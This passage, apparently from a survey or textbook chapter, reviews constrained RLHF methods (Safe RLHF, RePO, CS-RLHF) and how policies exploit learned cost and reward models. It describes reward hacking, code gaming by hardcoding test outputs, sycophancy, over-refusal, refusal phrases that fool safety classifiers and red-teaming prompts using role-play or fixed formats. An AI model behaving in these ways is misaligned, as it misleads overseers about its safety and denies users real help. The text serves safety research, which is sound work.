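Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for every possible response, so they constrained the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

The limit $d$ is zero, or lower for extra caution. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

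They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds with new prompts and labels each time. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. This is strong evidence that training against a learned cost can reduce harm that people recognize. However, the constraint itself doesn't require a reduction this large.

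### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a limit on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, which they call safety compensation. In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second response is unsafe.

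With these two costs, up to two thirds of a model's responses could be unsafe before the average cost exceeded zero. If the cost model rated the safe responses as even safer, at −20, the unsafe share could rise to 80%. Lowering the limit makes it harder for safe responses to offset unsafe ones, but a model can still meet the new limit by reducing the cost of its safe responses further.

This problem comes from averaging the costs. The cost model in the example correctly scores the second response as unsafe, so a more accurate cost model wouldn't help. A limit of zero would rule out every near miss for the delivery robot, whose costs can't be negative, but it rules out much less in Safe RLHF, where they can.

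The costs don't measure amounts of harm, either. Under the label terms of the loss, a cost of 5 corresponds to roughly a 99.3% chance that people would call the response unsafe, and a cost of −10 to a chance of about 0.005%. Reducing a response's cost from −10 to −20 lowers the average but protects nobody, because the response was already almost certainly safe.

Peng and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer, because the constraint was already satisfied.

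Separate results in *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) show the same pattern. The paper studies how to divide a response's score among its words and uses Safe RLHF as one of its baselines. With that baseline, LLaMA-7B had an average cost of −0.184, but only 67.23% of its responses counted as safe. With the paper's own method, LLaMA3-8B had an average cost of −0.102 and a safe share of 57.26%. Both shares come from the cost model, so any harm it missed would be additional.

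### Rectified constraints

Peng and colleagues' solution is to set negative costs to zero before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] \le 0.$$

Costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the model no longer passes. The rectified cost can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the model practically never gives an unsafe response.

Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sorts each batch of responses by the sign of the cost. For safe responses, it updates the model for helpfulness alone. For unsafe ones, it combines helpfulness and harm in the proportion $1 : \lambda$, so at $\lambda = 4$ harm makes up 80% of the weight. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises, up to a cap, after every batch with an unsafe response and never falls. When they applied RePO to the model that gave unsafe responses nearly half the time, the number of unsafe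 responses dropped.

It matters whether the rectification comes before or after the averaging. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply a fixed penalty weight to

$$\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big).$$

This rectifies the average cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones, and they acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation. Their costs lie between 0 and 1, which restricts how much a safe response can offset. But with a limit of 0.5, for example, a model could pass with half its responses unsafe, if the safe half cost 0.05 each and the unsafe half 0.90, for an average of 0.475.

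The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about this average. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ guarantees that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.05, the guarantee requires a weight of at least 200. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by experiment.

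Another approach constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the trained model lower costs than a reference model at every quantile, from its safest responses to its most harmful. It reports better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness. But its training constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile where the cost got worse. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −2 and half have a cost of 4, while the trained model's have costs of −10 and 5. The constraint counts the 8-point improvement in the safer half as an average improvement of 4, and ignores the 1-point increase in the more harmful half. A weighted version of the constraint can emphasize the upper quantiles. If it gave weight only to the upper half, the measured improvement in this example would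 be zero.

### Cost scores and independent judgments

Rectification makes the sign of each cost more important. If a harmful response is given a cost of −1, RePO treats it as safe and trains the model only to make it more helpful. A policy could therefore also exploit errors in the learned cost under a rectified constraint, if it can produce harmful responses that are wrongly scored as safe and those responses earn more reward.

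One way to look for exploitation is to compare the cost model's scores with judgments from another source. Peng and colleagues evaluated RePO with the same cost model used to train it, and also used GPT-4 to judge whether responses were safe. Their comparison includes SACPO, which trains directly on people's preferences without optimizing a cost model's scores.

| Version of Alpaca-7B | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
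|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |

GPT-4 also judged the model much safer after training with each of the three methods, but it ranked SACPO ahead of Safe RLHF, while the cost model ranked it behind. The difference between the two columns was 20 points before training, 39 after Safe RLHF, 24 after RePO and 21 after SACPO. Exploitation would produce roughly this pattern, with the smallest increase for SACPO, the only method that didn't optimize the cost model's scores.

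There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. GPT-4 mostly judged responses to different prompts, and harder prompts could also widen the difference. When Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama3.2-3B, the difference rose from 20 points before safety training to 31 with Safe RLHF, but it also rose to 29 with SACPO. They conclude from GPT-4's results that the models weren't overfitting to the cost model. Those results rule out the extreme case in which only the scores improved, but some of the improvement could still be specific to the cost model.

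*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing an improvement in scores alone. The method leaves the language model unchanged, samples several responses to each prompt, and picks the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The experiment with Llama-3.2-3B compared $\lambda = 0$, 0.6 and 2 on 1,024 prompts. A separate cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated the chosen responses very harmful at $\lambda = 0$ and much less harmful at the higher values, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed.

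They attribute this to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. A judge that merges the two qualities would miss a trade-off between them, so they recommend relying on the learned models. But the same judge rated responses as less harmful at higher $\lambda$ for three other methods, which steer the language model word by word, so it can detect at least some changes in harmlessness. The two cost models also learned from related collections of human preferences and may share errors. Human labels for the same responses could settle the question.

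Pandit and colleagues did collect human labels. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF model and a model trained by their own method, CS-RLHF. They scored every response with both methods' cost models. Human experts then checked the responses each cost model accepted as safe.

| Responses from | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Accepted but unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
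| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 |

Each cost model missed fewer harmful responses from the language model trained against it than from the other language model. The CS-RLHF cost model accepted 56 harmful responses from its own language model and 72 from the other, and the Safe RLHF cost model accepted 8 from its own and 13 from the other. If training had exploited the cost models, each would have missed more from its own language model, so these counts are evidence against severe exploitation on ordinary prompts. The evidence is limited because each method had only one language model, and because a safer language model gives a cost model fewer harmful responses to miss.

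The same paper reports a more dramatic result on 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as innocent ones. CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but only the CS-RLHF cost model judged whether they were safe. People also compared the two models' responses to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. They found CS-RLHF's response less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. This advantage is smaller, but it doesn't depend on either cost model.

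### Keywords and refusal phrases

In the 1,000-prompt test, the Safe RLHF cost model also wrongly flagged many safe responses. It accepted only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's responses, although people confirmed that at least 714 were safe. Pandit and colleagues argue that it reacts to alarming keywords instead of meaning. For instance, it flagged a reply that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith, and a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical".

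The Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32 on two language models' responses to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. Human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92, and the CS-RLHF cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96.

However, the responses that the CS-RLHF cost model accepted were no more likely to be safe than those the older cost model accepted. Among the Safe RLHF model's responses, people judged 9.2% of those the CS-RLHF cost model accepted to be unsafe, compared with 8.5% for the older one. The CS-RLHF cost model had the advantage of accepting many more safe responses, but it also accepted 72 harmful ones, compared with 8 for the older model. That matters to anyone using a cost model to screen out harmful responses.

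The number of false alarms is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which a cost model from the Safe RLHF project accepted over 90% of a Safe RLHF model's responses. Different prompts or different versions of the cost model may explain the discrepancy.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the older cost model has a structural flaw. By their count, five responses to a prompt produce 10 comparisons but only 5 safety labels, so the comparisons could dominate training and push a safe response's cost above zero just because it is slightly worse than other safe ones. This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison comes with the labels of both responses, so 10 comparisons bring 20 label terms. The comparison and label terms also needn't conflict. For five safe responses, costs of −1, −3, −5, −7 and −9 would satisfy every comparison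 and every label. A real network can still get such cases wrong, especially when the rankings are noisy, but the number of comparisons alone doesn't show that it will.

CS-RLHF drops the comparisons and trains its cost model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues had earlier tried a plain safety classifier as the cost and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did. The two papers used different data and training methods, so it is unclear whether comparisons help or hurt.

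Other surface cues can make harmful text look safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that several widely used safety classifiers are more likely to pass harmful text if it contains a refusal phrase, probably because refusals in their training data are almost always labeled harmless. For a constrained agent, such misses matter more than false alarms, because a policy could use them to lower its measured cost without becoming safer. But the study tested fixed classifiers on edited text, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would find the same weakness.

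### Over-refusal

A model can also lower its cost by refusing too often. Refusing a harmless question gives the user no help, but it is safe and the cost model correctly scores it that way, so this usually isn't exploitation as defined earlier. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes overly cautious and overly long replies among its examples of reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names over-refusal as one of the main forms of hacking in a task where a model receives an image and a question and must decide whether to answer.

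In Safe RLHF, the reward model should discourage needless refusals because people rate them as unhelpful. Safety compensation weakens this protection. Suppose a good answer to a cooking question has a cost of −4 and a harmful answer to another question has a cost of 5. The average is 0.5, which is over the limit. If the model refuses the cooking question, at a cost of −10, the average falls to −2.5, and the model meets the limit while still giving the harmful answer. Under a rectified constraint, −4 and −10 both count as zero, so refusing the cooking question would not lower the average.

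This may partly explain why RePO didn't reduce helpfulness. On Alpaca-7B, it raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. But these scores came from the reward model used in RePO's training, so they have the same weakness as the cost model's safety rates.

The definition of harm affects refusals too. Pandit and colleagues label as unsafe any response that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intention. Under that rule, accurate information for the novelist could count as harmful. Even so, people judged CS-RLHF's responses more helpful 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times, with 67 ties, so the stricter labels didn't make the model less helpful overall.

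A more direct safeguard is to judge responses to harmless requests separately. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), GPT-4o rewards refusals of harmful requests and penalizes refusals of harmless ones. This requires someone to sort the training prompts in advance. In a constrained problem, designers could instead add a second limit, on the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that used needless refusals to offset harmful answers would then break the second limit.

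### What a high-confidence test guarantees

HC-RLHF, the method described earlier that uses a held-out safety test, guarantees with a chosen probability that the model it returns meets the limit on expected learned cost. The guarantee doesn't apply to individual responses. If half of a model's responses had a learned cost of −10 and half had a learned cost of 5, the model would pass a limit of zero because the average is −2.5, and more test data would make it pass more reliably.

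The guarantee also assumes that prompts after deployment resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. The test doesn't account for either change.

The limit itself is also hard to interpret, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons and leaves out the label terms that Dai and colleagues used. In the serial killer example, costs of 2 and −3 then fit the data exactly as well as costs of 6 and 1, because only the difference matters. Adding the same number to every cost leaves the training loss unchanged but can affect whether a language model passes the test. A limit of zero could therefore be strict or lenient, and so could −12, the lowest limit that HC-RLHF met. Designers could fix this by labeling a sample of responses and adjusting the limit to match the labels.

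A high-confidence test could also use human verdicts instead of learned costs. If people check 300 randomly chosen responses and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful responses is below about 1%. This holds however inaccurate the cost model is, as long as the reviewers recognize harm and the prompts don't change. The test also avoids safety compensation, because a very safe response can't cancel out a harmful one.

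### Constraints against reward overoptimization

Constraints can also limit how far training pushes a learned score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) show why this is useful in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained a reward model on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for people. Optimizing the learned reward too far could reduce the gold score, even as the learned reward kept rising.

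Moskovitz et al. (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, study systems in which several reward models score different qualities of a response. They use constraints to keep each score in the range where it is still a useful guide to quality, with Lagrange multipliers setting each reward model's weight during training. This improved performance in their evaluations. They also developed a way to find these ranges during a single training run.

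*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. Researchers first train a model to maximize the learned reward without restraint and plot its gold score along the way. The proxy point is the learned reward at which the gold score peaks. They then train again, keeping the model as close as possible to its starting version while requiring the learned reward to reach the proxy point. If the gold score peaks at a learned reward of 6, the second training run gives no incentive to raise the learned reward to 7.

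This is better support for the claim that constraints curb reward hacking than the grid experiment in the first section, which used a fixed penalty. It works because the limit comes from an evaluator that training doesn't optimize against. If that evaluator is another learned model, the limit is only as reliable as that model's judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts.

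The same idea could help with learned costs. Designers could find the cost below which people notice no further reduction in harm, and stop lowering it there. Safe RLHF already does something similar, because the multiplier falls once the average cost is under the limit. But the policy could still produce harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

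## Retraining cost models on the policy's own behavior

When a policy behaves harmfully and its cost model scores the behavior as safe, people can label that behavior and retrain the cost model on it. They then train the policy against the new cost model, label a sample of what it does, and repeat the retraining. Chirra and colleagues train their cost classifiers this way, as does Safe RLHF with its cost model. The labelers don't need to know in advance where the cost model is wrong, because they can find the errors the policy exploits by looking at its behavior.

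### Why labels on visited states help

In the earlier example of a camera classifier, 100 of 10,000 test images showed a pedestrian's coat filling the frame, and the classifier scored them all as safe. Suppose its training data has the same size and mix, and engineers label another 10,000 images with that mix. Coat images then make up 200 of 20,000, still 1%, so misclassifying all of them adds little to the training loss. If the engineers instead label 10,000 images from the trained policy, which spends 95% of its steps right behind pedestrians, coat images make up 9,600 of 20,000, or 48%. Misclassifying them all would then make the loss very high, so training corrects the error.

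The difference is greatest for states missing from the old data. Chirra and colleagues argue that a cost classifier is prone to errors on these states because the policy keeps changing and reaches states that nobody has labeled.

As with cost critics, retraining corrects underestimated costs better than overestimated ones, because the policy avoids states whose cost is overestimated and the labelers may never see them. The errors that remain after many rounds should therefore tend to be overestimates, which make the policy too cautious and reduce reward.

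Each repair also changes which behavior earns the most. Suppose the delivery robot uses one of four driving styles for all its shifts, and its measured cost may not exceed 2 near misses per shift. These are invented figures:

| Driving style | Parcels | True near misses | Measured, round 1 | Measured, round 2 | Measured, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind pedestrians | 45 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
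| Through a dark underpass | 42 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fast on open sidewalks | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow on open sidewalks | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, the robot follows pedestrians closely, with a measured cost of 0 and a true cost of 9. People label the footage, and the retrained classifier counts all 9 near misses. But none of the labeled footage shows the underpass, because the robot didn't go there. In round 2, driving through the underpass has the highest reward of the styles that appear to meet the limit, so the robot switches to it, with a measured cost of 1 and a true cost of 6. After people label more footage, the robot drives slowly on open sidewalks, and both costs are 1.

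The engineers could discover the 6 near misses only by labeling what the new policy did. The measured cost didn't reveal them, since it was under the limit in every round. Testing the retrained classifier on the footage from round 1 wouldn't have revealed them either, since the classifier scored that footage perfectly.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran this loop three times. In each round, they generated three to six responses per prompt with the latest language model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model further. By the second round, the model handled most of the original harmful prompts safely, so they began red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers) and added the prompts that succeeded.

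| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the responses | Original Alpaca-7B | Model from round 1 | Model from round 2 |
| Red-teaming | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The paper's text gives the share of harmful responses only for the original model (53.08%) and the final one (2.45%). Scores from a cost model trained on labels from all three rounds suggest that harm fell in the first two rounds and that the third mainly made the model more helpful.

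The falling accuracy in the last row fits the idea that each round leaves harder cases, although the test data may also have changed in other ways. Red-teaming did find harder cases. Some successful prompts asked the model to play a role, list the advantages of something harmful, or answer in a fixed format. Others produced answers that were only partly refusals. For example, when someone asked about the ideal murder weapon, the model from round 1 said it couldn't answer but then discussed suitable weapons, while the final model refused.

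Dai and colleagues describe such answers as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless. These answers could also indicate exploitation, since Feng and colleagues found that refusal phrases make some safety classifiers pass harmful text. Comparing the first cost model's scores for these answers with human labels would help show which explanation is right.

The total reduction in harm is large, but it's hard to say how much of it came from relabeling. Between the first and second rounds, the researchers also added red-teaming and lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3. They didn't train a model just once on the labels from all three rounds, because they needed the intermediate models for red-teaming, so the extra labels might explain the improvement just as well as the repeated rounds do.

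In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a more controlled experiment, on reward instead of cost. They replaced human labelers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its labels as ground truth. In each of four rounds, they used it to label responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a much smaller reward model on the labels, and trained a language model against the smaller one. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but every version of the procedure still showed a little after the fourth. For most versions, performance gains diminished after three rounds.

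They also compared ways to start each round. Restarting from the original language model was robust but limited how far optimization could go. Methods that built on the previous round's model often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Safe RLHF continued from the previous round's model, so it could have had this problem, although its final harm rate shows no sign of it.

### Searching for failures before the policy finds them

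Relabeling usually finds an error only after a policy has exploited it. Adversarial training searches for errors in advance by alternating between finding inputs where a model fails and retraining the model on them.

This approach suits safety certificates such as barrier functions, which define a region that should contain no unsafe states and that the policy should never leave. A computer with a model of how the system moves can check both conditions at any state without asking a person.

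Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, used this to train agents with no safety violations during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and repeats four steps:

1. Collect data by trying noisy versions of the policy's actions. If the models predict that none of them stays in the certified region, use the policy's own action.
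2. Train an ensemble of models on the data to predict the next state.
3. Retrain the certificate $h$ on states where it fails.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it within the certified region.

The third step solves

$$\min_h \; \max_{s:\,h(s)\ge 0} \; \max_{s'\in \hat T(s)} \; -h(s'),$$

where $\hat T(s)$ is the set of next states that the ensemble predicts under the current policy. Suppose $h$ is 0.20 at some state and three models predict next states with values of 0.10, 0.04 and −0.03. The lowest value is negative, so the policy might leave the region, and training adjusts $h$ to remove the failure. CRABS keeps many candidate states at once and moves them partly at random toward worse failures, so that they don't all end up at the same one. It also rewards a larger certified region, because otherwise the agent might have little room to explore.

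Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a pole or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best policies had to stay close to the safety boundary, for instance by swinging the pole as far as possible without letting it drop to horizontal. CRABS had no safety violations in four runs per task. The comparison algorithms had many, with at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple pendulum task. However, one of them earned more reward than CRABS on two tasks. A version of CRABS with a hand-written certificate also had many violations, so learning the certificate seems to have mattered.

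These tasks had only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee. Their search could miss a failure, or all the models in the ensemble could be wrong about the same state.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro et al., 2026) proposes a way to find certificate failures that a common search method can miss. The common method starts from a few states and follows the gradient toward worse violations. It explores only the area around those states, so it can find nothing even when a large region of failures lies elsewhere. The proposed algorithm samples states from the whole space and checks the certificate at each one. Decision trees then learn to divide the space into boxes and identify those likely to contain failures. The algorithm draws more states from these boxes, keeps the ones where the certificate fails,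 and retrains the certificate on them.

When this search finds no failures for a set number of steps, the algorithm calls an exhaustive verifier. The verifier can prove that the certificate is valid everywhere, return a failure, or end without an answer. These are averages over three runs per task:

| Task | Safe states certified, local search | Safe states certified, enumeration | Verifier calls, enumeration |
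|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 97% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Unicycle | 94% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Cart Pole | 46% | 45% | 2.0 |
| Robot Arm | 49% | 70% | 7.0 |
| RoboRacer (model car) | No certificate in 150 minutes | 62% | 6.3 |

Enumeration helped most on the robot arm and the model car. It was also faster on every task (29 minutes instead of 133 on the robot arm, for example). When Clement and colleagues replaced it with uniform random sampling, they got no certificate for the robot arm within 5,000 steps, whereas enumeration needed about 2,100.

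The number of verifier calls shows that a search that finds no failures proves little. Each call followed a period in which enumeration found no failures, but on the robot arm an average of about six calls failed to produce a certificate before one succeeded.

Exhaustive verification is feasible here because the networks are tiny, with two layers of 32 units, and the systems have at most six state variables. A classifier that reads camera images is far larger. The proof also covers a learned model of the system, not the system itself. The researchers had verified the certificate for the model car's backup controller, but in a more realistic simulator with a steering delay and other disturbances, that controller hit an obstacle in 4 of 5 runs when it drove alone. With the complete safety filter, which could also brake, the car had no collisions in five runs.

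### Adversarial auditing of a reward model

No formula can check whether a text response is really harmful, so red-teaming a model that scores text relies on people to judge. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automate much of the search in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, though for a reward model rather than a cost model.

One method trains two networks against each other while the reward model stays fixed. A language model called the Hacker learns to write responses that get a high reward and escape detection. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. Afterward, a new language model trains on the reward multiplied by $A^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward, while one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%.

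These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means passing visible tests by a trick, such as writing the expected outputs into the program. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Code gaming | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.1% |
| Ordinary PPO | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 32.3% | 43.1% |
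| PPO with the Auditor | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Retraining the reward model once removed much of the problem, which supports the basic idea of the loop, but code gaming remained far more common than before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor does better because it works throughout training, while a policy can eventually get around a one-time repair. This explanation is doubtful, because the Auditor doesn't change during the final training either, so a policy could learn to get around it too. The Auditor's advantage may instead come from the internal activations, which separate good responses from exploits better than the reward does, or from its repeated contests with the Hacker.

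An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit may also miss others. Auditors trained on code gaming and tested on another task, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

For the method to work with costs, the auditor would have to raise a suspicious response's cost instead of multiplying it by a small number, which would make the response more attractive.

### Labels without unsafe visits

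A policy usually has to do something harmful before anyone can label the behavior. A chatbot in training mainly harms the people who read its responses, but a robot can injure someone. Luo and Ma argue that an algorithm can't avoid violations during training if it learns what is unsafe only by comparing safe and unsafe trajectories.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) move unsafe practice into a learned model of the environment, where they train a safety filter to avoid both failures and states where the model is uncertain. The real agent then explores with this filter in place. Its data make the model certain about more states, so the next filter can be less strict. On a cart-and-pole task, the agent failed at most once in each of ten runs. On that task and on Walker, a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, the method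 had at least 100 times fewer failures than the comparison algorithms. Performance on Walker stopped improving, however, and Eisele and colleagues suspect that the method expands the region of certainty too slowly in systems with many variables.

This method and CRABS both need a definition of failure in advance. They predict whether the agent will reach a state already known to be unsafe, but they can't identify harmful states that nobody listed. When the cost has to be learned, people could label simulated behavior instead. This avoids real accidents only if the simulator shows the harm realistically enough for the labelers to recognize it.

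### Choosing what to relabel

Chirra and colleagues ask for labels when a trajectory contains enough new states, so the number of requests falls as the policy reaches fewer new states. Low and colleagues, in their work on TraCeS, instead choose trajectories whose predicted violation is above a threshold. On one simulated task, their method used 3,000 labeled trajectories and Chirra and colleagues' method used about 3,200. Both policies met the cost limit and earned similar reward (40.6 and 41.9).

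Choosing trajectories by predicted violation is a poor way to find exploitation, though, because a policy in a blind spot of the cost model has a low predicted violation and its trajectories aren't chosen. The robot that followed pedestrians had a measured cost of 0, so it would never have been checked under this rule.

Trajectories that combine high reward with low measured cost are a better place to look, since a policy that exploits its cost model produces both. Some of them will be real successes, but labeling those is also useful because it can correct false alarms where caution sacrifices a lot of reward. Eisele and colleagues do something similar when they train their filter. They start extra practice runs from states in failed runs, where the filter needs improvement, and in high-reward runs, where too strict a filter would do the most damage. Without these extra starting states,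 the cart-and-pole task had more failures and slightly lower reward. They removed both groups of states together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered more.

Near-failures help locate the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior without an accident. But a policy that has become safe produces fewer of them, so a model trained only on recent behavior can become inaccurate near that boundary. For this reason, *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps old unsafe and near-boundary steps in a large store of training data, much as MICE keeps a memory of unsafe states. In simulation, its humanoid robot reached a safety rate of 99.95% on a task that combined walking with avoidance, while keeping 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. These results are for the whole method, not the stored data alone.

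A retrained cost model can repeat old errors if its training data no longer includes earlier failures. Suppose the engineers retrain the delivery robot's classifier after round 2 using only the latest footage, all of it from the underpass. The new classifier might again miss people whose coats fill the frame. In round 3, the robot would then go back to following pedestrians, delivering 45 parcels with 9 near misses. If the engineers kept retraining this way, the classifier could alternate between the two errors indefinitely.

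Wolf and colleagues tested three ways to handle old labels: keeping all of them, keeping only the latest, and drawing a fixed-size sample from every round. Keeping all of them worked far better, but each round of training takes longer than the last. Beigi and colleagues save memory by storing exploits that the Auditor still misses and deleting those it now detects easily, but a later version of the Auditor could stop detecting the deleted ones.

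### Errors that the labelers share

The loop can only correct errors that its labelers notice. Suppose the footage from the underpass is so dark that people also see just 1 of the 6 near misses. Their labels then repeat the classifier's mistake, so the robot keeps using the underpass in every later round. The measured cost stays at 1, and the loop appears to have finished successfully.

More rounds of retraining can make this problem worse. Each round corrects errors visible to the labelers, so a growing share of the remaining rewarding violations are ones they can't detect. Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment is a best case because its simulated labeler was correct by definition.

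Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, re-examined at least 10% of every batch, and accepted a batch only if the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. Checking labels against other labels in this way catches careless work, but not harm that both the annotators and the researchers overlook. For the robot, a better check would use different evidence, such as a second camera with its own light or reports from pedestrians.

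### When the loop has converged

The retraining loop has converged if another round would correct no important errors in the cost model. A new policy trained against the latest model should meet the limit on true cost, and the model's error in predicting that policy's cost should be no larger than its error for a policy never optimized against it.

Several signs of stability are weaker evidence than they seem. The measured cost can stay under the limit while the policy moves from one cost-model error to another. Under Chirra and colleagues' rule, requests for labels can stop because the policy no longer reaches new states, even if it has settled in a blind spot. Flat performance doesn't show that overoptimization has ended, since some remained in Wolf and colleagues' experiment after the gains had diminished.

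A stronger test would be to freeze the cost model and train several new policies against it from different random starting points, with more optimization than the final policy will get. Judges who didn't supply the training labels would then check a random sample of each policy's behavior, because trajectories chosen for novelty or high reward don't show the average cost. Engineers should also rerun the cost model on every failure from earlier rounds and search for new failures, using an exhaustive verifier if the system is small enough.

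Safe RLHF's final evaluation is close to such a test because people judged a model trained against the newest cost model. But the evaluation covered only one sequence of training runs, and Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final judgments.

Repeating the test after every round and stopping at the first pass brings back the selection effect. A policy with exactly 1% harmful responses passes the earlier check of 300 responses about 5% of the time, but if five such policies are tested, one per round, at least one passes about 22% of the time. Checking 459 responses per round lowers each policy's chance of passing to 1%, which keeps the chance that any of the five passes below 5%.
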